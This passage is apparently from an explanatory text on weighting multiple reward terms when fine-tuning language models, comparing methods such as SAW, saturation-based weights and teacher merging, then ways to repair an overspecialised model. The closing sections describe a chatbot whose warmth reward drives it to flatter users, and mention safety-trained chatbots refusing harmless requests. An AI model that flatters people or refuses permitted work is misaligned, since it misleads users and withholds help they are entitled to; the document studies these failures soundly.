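The method computes both statistics over the whole batch. If a term can be negative, the method first subtracts that term's lowest possible score. With GDPO, it also multiplies the weights by n so they average 1.

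Suppose a model is learning to call software tools. Its correctness score, which runs from −3 to 3, has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the minimum of −3 raises the average to 4, so the CV is 0.25. Half the responses pass the format test, so the format score has an average of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a CV of 1. The weights are therefore 0.2 for correctness and 0.8 for format, or 0.4 and 1.6 with GDPO.

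A response might score one standard deviation above its group's average on format and 1.5 below it on correctness. With equal weights of 1, these add up to −0.5, so training makes the response less likely, but with the new weights the sum is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so training makes it more likely. Once 95% of responses pass the format test, the format reward's CV falls to 0.23 and the two weights become almost equal.

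He et al. tested this on tool calling with two Qwen2.5 models. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, before the format reward had risen much. SAW then gave format more weight, and the format reward reached its plateau sooner. The table shows accuracy on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. The gradient-based method sets the weights by comparing the directions in which the reward terms push the model.

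| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

SAW's gains over equal weights range from 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model but describe no repeated training runs, so chance could explain differences this small. SAW has a clearer advantage in speed over the gradient-based method, lengthening each training step by less than 3% compared with 159–189%.

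On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same language model produced both the training rewards and the final scores, so the test could not reveal a flaw in the model's judgments.

The CV also depends on where a scale starts. If the designers had entered −9 instead of −3 as the lowest possible correctness score, the CV in the example would fall from 0.25 to 0.1 and the weight on correctness from 0.2 to 0.09, even though the responses were the same. He et al. acknowledge this weakness. They also tested only two rewards at a time.

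### Weighting terms by the room left to improve

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes a rule based on saturation, which is how far a term's average has risen from its minimum towards its maximum:

s_k = (average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

adjusted weight = w_k·(1 − s_k)^γ

The adjusted weights replace the set weights in GDPO. The exponent γ controls the strength of the adjustment, and γ = 0 gives ordinary GDPO.

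Suppose brevity averages 0.95 out of 1, correctness averages 0.5 and both have a set weight of 1. The new rule then gives correctness 5.6 times the weight of brevity at γ = 0.75 and ten times at γ = 1. GDPO raises the probability of a response that is 1.2 standard deviations above average on brevity and 0.6 below on correctness, but the new rule lowers it if γ is above log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30.

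If a share p of responses pass a pass/fail term, SAW with GRPO gives the term an effective weight proportional to 1 − p, assuming that the term's spread within groups matches its spread over the batch. The saturation rule also gives a weight proportional to 1 − p when γ = 1. With GDPO, SAW's effective weight is instead proportional to √((1 − p)/p), which is about ten times larger at a pass rate of 1% than at 50%.

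The methods differ in how they handle a term stuck at a low score. If clarity scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.01, their CV is 0.03, so SAW gives clarity very little weight. The saturation rule gives it a large weight because the average is 70% of the scale below the maximum, while the separate standardisation magnifies the tiny differences between responses.

In the main mathematics tests, with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the saturation rule gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5%. Overlong responses became more common in 10 comparisons but never exceeded 1.7%. Each mathematics result came from a single training run. On programming tasks, pass rates rose by 0.6 to 2.3 points on three tests and fell on a fourth.

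Another comparison used repeated runs of DeepSeek-R1-7B, with rewards for correctness and length. The length reward was at its maximum up to 1,024 tokens and zero from 2,048 tokens.

| Training | AIME | AMC | MATH | Minerva | Average | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 62.6% | 60.0% | 18.4% | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 22.2% | 51.4% | 70.9% | 25.7% | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 11.1% | 51.0% | 71.5% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 508 |
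| SAW | 25.6% | 61.9% | 75.1% | 27.2% | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation rule, γ = 0.75 | 28.3% | 65.1% | 77.0% | 29.2% | 49.9% | 856 |

SAW and the saturation rule recovered much of the average accuracy that GDPO lost, mainly by allowing longer answers. The 2.5-point gap between them is uncertain because the saturation rule had only two runs and the averages varied by about two points between runs. Even the saturation rule left AIME accuracy far below its level before training.

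### Learning progress and what designers value

Both rules make sense only if a term with low or widely varying scores deserves more effort. That assumption is reasonable for correctness, where designers want the highest possible score, but not for a trait that is good only in moderation.

In the earlier example of a chatbot giving feedback on a poem, warmth ran from 0 to 2, and true value peaked when average warmth was about 0.70. At that point, the saturation rule would treat 65% of the scale as room to improve. If the reward also had an accuracy term with a 95% pass rate, the rule at γ = 1 would give warmth 13 times the weight of accuracy, and SAW would give it 3.6 times the weight. Both would encourage more warmth at the point where it starts to lower true value. Designers could avoid this by replacing the maximum score in the saturation formula with their own target and setting the weight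 to zero above it, but they would then have to choose a threshold again.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* partly tests the assumption by corrupting the length reward of a 3-billion-parameter model. In one set of runs, about 30% of responses received a length reward of zero whatever their length. This capped the average length reward at about 0.7, so the term appeared only partly learned even when the model had fully learned it. At γ = 0.75, the term's weight could not fall below 0.41 times its set value, whereas the weight of an uncorrupted term averaging 0.99 would fall to 0.03 times its set value.

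The corruption reduced correctness by 2.1 points under the saturation rule, 2.3 under SAW, 5.9 under GDPO and 10.2 under DVAO. Training without corruption had raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 points, so DVAO lost almost all of its gain. When only 10% of responses were affected, no method lost more than 0.4 points. These figures come from single runs. The corruption was also arbitrary, so the model could not learn to exploit it as it could a reward that favours flattery.

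### Giving each prompt a single reward

Another approach draws one reward term at random for each prompt and uses only that term to compare the responses to that prompt. Differences in scale between the terms then no longer matter, and the probability of drawing each term replaces its weight.

Randomly assigning each group to one reward does not change the balance on average. A response's average advantage is the same weighted sum that GDPO computes before its final rescaling, with the assignment probabilities as weights. The random draw only adds noise to this average. In a group assigned to brevity, training favours the shortest answer even if it is wrong, and only groups assigned to correctness counteract this.

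Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, tested the approach on CosyVoice 3.0, a model that reads text aloud in a given speaker's voice. They rewarded similarity to the speaker, intelligibility to speech-recognition software and predicted audio quality. With one reward per prompt, the scores oscillated early in training and then rose more slowly than with a weighted sum of the rewards, each divided by its standard deviation over the batch. The only evidence is training curves on 200 test sentences, but they chose the weighted sum on that basis.

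They then varied the weight on audio quality. At 0.2, quality stayed near its starting level, and at 1.0 it improved quickly but voice similarity rose more slowly. They settled on 0.4, with weights of 1 on the other two terms. In the main Chinese test, the final model's similarity score rose from 0.830 to 0.859, but its transcription error rate also rose, from 1.20% to 1.26%.

### Training specialists and merging them

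*SMOPD* trains a separate teacher for each reward term. For tool calling, one teacher is trained with a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on format, and the other with these weights reversed. A student model then writes its own responses. At each token, both teachers supply probabilities for their 16 most likely next tokens, and the student learns to match the average of the two. Meanwhile, ordinary GDPO training with equal weights rewards good complete responses.

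The first two rows of the table give the sum of the accuracy and format rewards on 80 test prompts. The last two give accuracy on API-Bank, a separate tool-calling test.

| Test and model size | GRPO | GDPO | Accuracy teacher | Format teacher | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, 1.5 billion | 1.787 | 1.849 | 1.791 | 2.746 | 2.740 |
| Reward, 3 billion | 2.758 | 2.728 | 2.745 | 2.712 | 2.738 |
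| API-Bank, 1.5 billion | 79.4% | 83.6% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 87.1% |
| API-Bank, 3 billion | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 77.4% |

Merging showed no benefit on the training rewards. The smaller student improved on GDPO by 48%, but the format teacher alone did just as well, and plain GRPO did best at the larger size. The best evidence for merging is the smaller student's API-Bank score, which is 3.5 points above GDPO's and at least six points above either teacher's.

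With rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the merged student scored higher than GDPO on all three models tested, by 0.071, 0.148 and 0.007 points. The same reward models supplied the training signal and the final scores, so these gains could include over-optimisation. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a student that only copied the teachers scored 5.544, while one that also had GDPO training scored 5.639. Imitation can at best reproduce the average of the teachers, but GDPO training can continue to improve the reward.

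*SMOPD* also tested whether the student should copy a teacher more closely when the student is failing on that teacher's reward. Two versions, which also took the teachers' confidence into account, scored 2.684 and 2.690 on the smaller model's tool-calling reward, below the 2.740 from a plain average. They brought no consistent benefit elsewhere. Emphasising a reward because the student did poorly on it therefore did not reliably improve even the measured scores.

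Developers can also merge specialists by averaging their parameters, a method called Rewarded Soups. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, warn that the merged model may do badly on every reward if conflicting objectives have driven the specialists far apart. They propose averaging the specialists every m steps and restarting all of them from the result. Merging after every step is equivalent to training on the weighted sum, while merging only at the end gives Rewarded Soups. Their analysis suggests that an intermediate value of m may work best, but it assumes bowl-shaped loss functions, which large networks do not have.

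### Repairing a trained model

If overspecialisation is noticed only after training, the simplest repair is to return to an earlier checkpoint. This removes everything the model has learned since then, including useful skills. It also leaves any fault that was already present, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did. If training resumes with the same reward, the overspecialisation is likely to return.

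Retraining without the faulty term removes the incentive for the habit, but the result depends on the starting point. Nothing in particular should make the habit spread if retraining starts from a checkpoint saved before the term took effect. The habit may persist if retraining starts from the damaged model, because Reflection's equation predicts no change in a habit that no longer affects the score. A KL penalty can also preserve the damage. Suppose the poem chatbot has trained with a warmth weight of 3, so 48.4% of its replies are flattering. If its developers make this model the new reference and set the warmth weight to zero, the optimum is the damaged model. A penalty measured against the original model would instead reduce the flattery.

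Filtering training data stops a later model from learning a habit by imitation. If a habit appears in 1% of the data, removing 90% of those examples leaves it in about 0.1%. That lowers the habit's log-odds by 2.3, but a reward that still favours it can raise them by the same amount. A filter also misses habits nobody has listed, and it cannot change a model that has already learned from the data.

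Interpolation looks for a compromise between the old model and the new one. Suppose both are exact optima under the same KL penalty and differ only in the weight on one term, w_old and w_new. The developers can combine their probabilities for each response as

π(y) ∝ π_old(y)^(1−λ) · π_new(y)^λ

which gives exactly the optimum for a weight of (1 − λ)·w_old + λ·w_new. In the chatbot example, with weights of 0 and 3, setting λ to 0.28 gives a weight of about 0.83, where the average true value reaches its peak of 1.44. Choosing the new model at random for 28% of replies would give only 1.12, because nearly half of those replies would still be flattering.

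A language model produces one token at a time, so combining the two models' next-token probabilities only approximates this formula, and it requires running both models. Averaging their parameters produces a single model but does not give the same guarantee about its behaviour. Interpolation also keeps part of every change between the two models, including unwanted changes.

An instruction at deployment can suppress a habit within hours because it requires no training. But the habit remains in the network, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5, and can reappear when the instruction is absent or the model does not follow it.

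### When a repair goes too far

Developers may also try to remove a habit by penalising it, which can produce the opposite fault. Suppose they penalise warmth while keeping the damaged chatbot as the reference model. The new penalty subtracts from the old weight, so if the old weight was 3, a penalty of 2 has the same effect as training the original model with a warmth weight of 1.

| Penalty on warmth | Blunt | Warm | Flattering | Average true value |
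|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 48.2% | 48.4% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 32.0% | 59.9% | 8.1% | **1.44** |
| 3 | 58.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% | 1.36 |
| 5 | 91.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 1.08 |

Flattery falls at every step, so a team that measured only flattery would keep raising the penalty and end up with a blunt chatbot. Penalising only flattering replies would be safer, because it leaves the ratio of warm to blunt replies unchanged. A large penalty of this kind would bring the average true value to about 1.93, but it requires a test that reliably distinguishes flattery from honest warmth.

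The runs with DeepSeek-R1-7B are close to a measured case of overcorrection. The length reward was meant to shorten long answers, and an answer of 1,000 tokens already earned the full length reward. But after GDPO training, answers averaged 487 tokens, and AIME accuracy fell from 50.0% to 22.2%. This may be because GDPO penalises rare overlong answers heavily, which encourages the model to stay well below the limit. However, accuracy rose by 10.9 points on MATH and 7.3 on Minerva. The 4,096-token limit in the tests may have cut off some of the untrained model's longer answers, so its scores could be too low.

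Penalties for side effects in SafeLife also pushed agents from carelessness towards inaction, and safety training has produced chatbots that refuse harmless requests. None of these cases involved a penalty added to repair damage from an earlier reweighting, so they are only indirect evidence of how often such repairs overcorrect. Complaints that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o fit the same pattern but do not measure it. A team can check for overcorrection by raising the penalty in small steps and tracking both the targeted fault and its opposite, such as flattery and bluntness.
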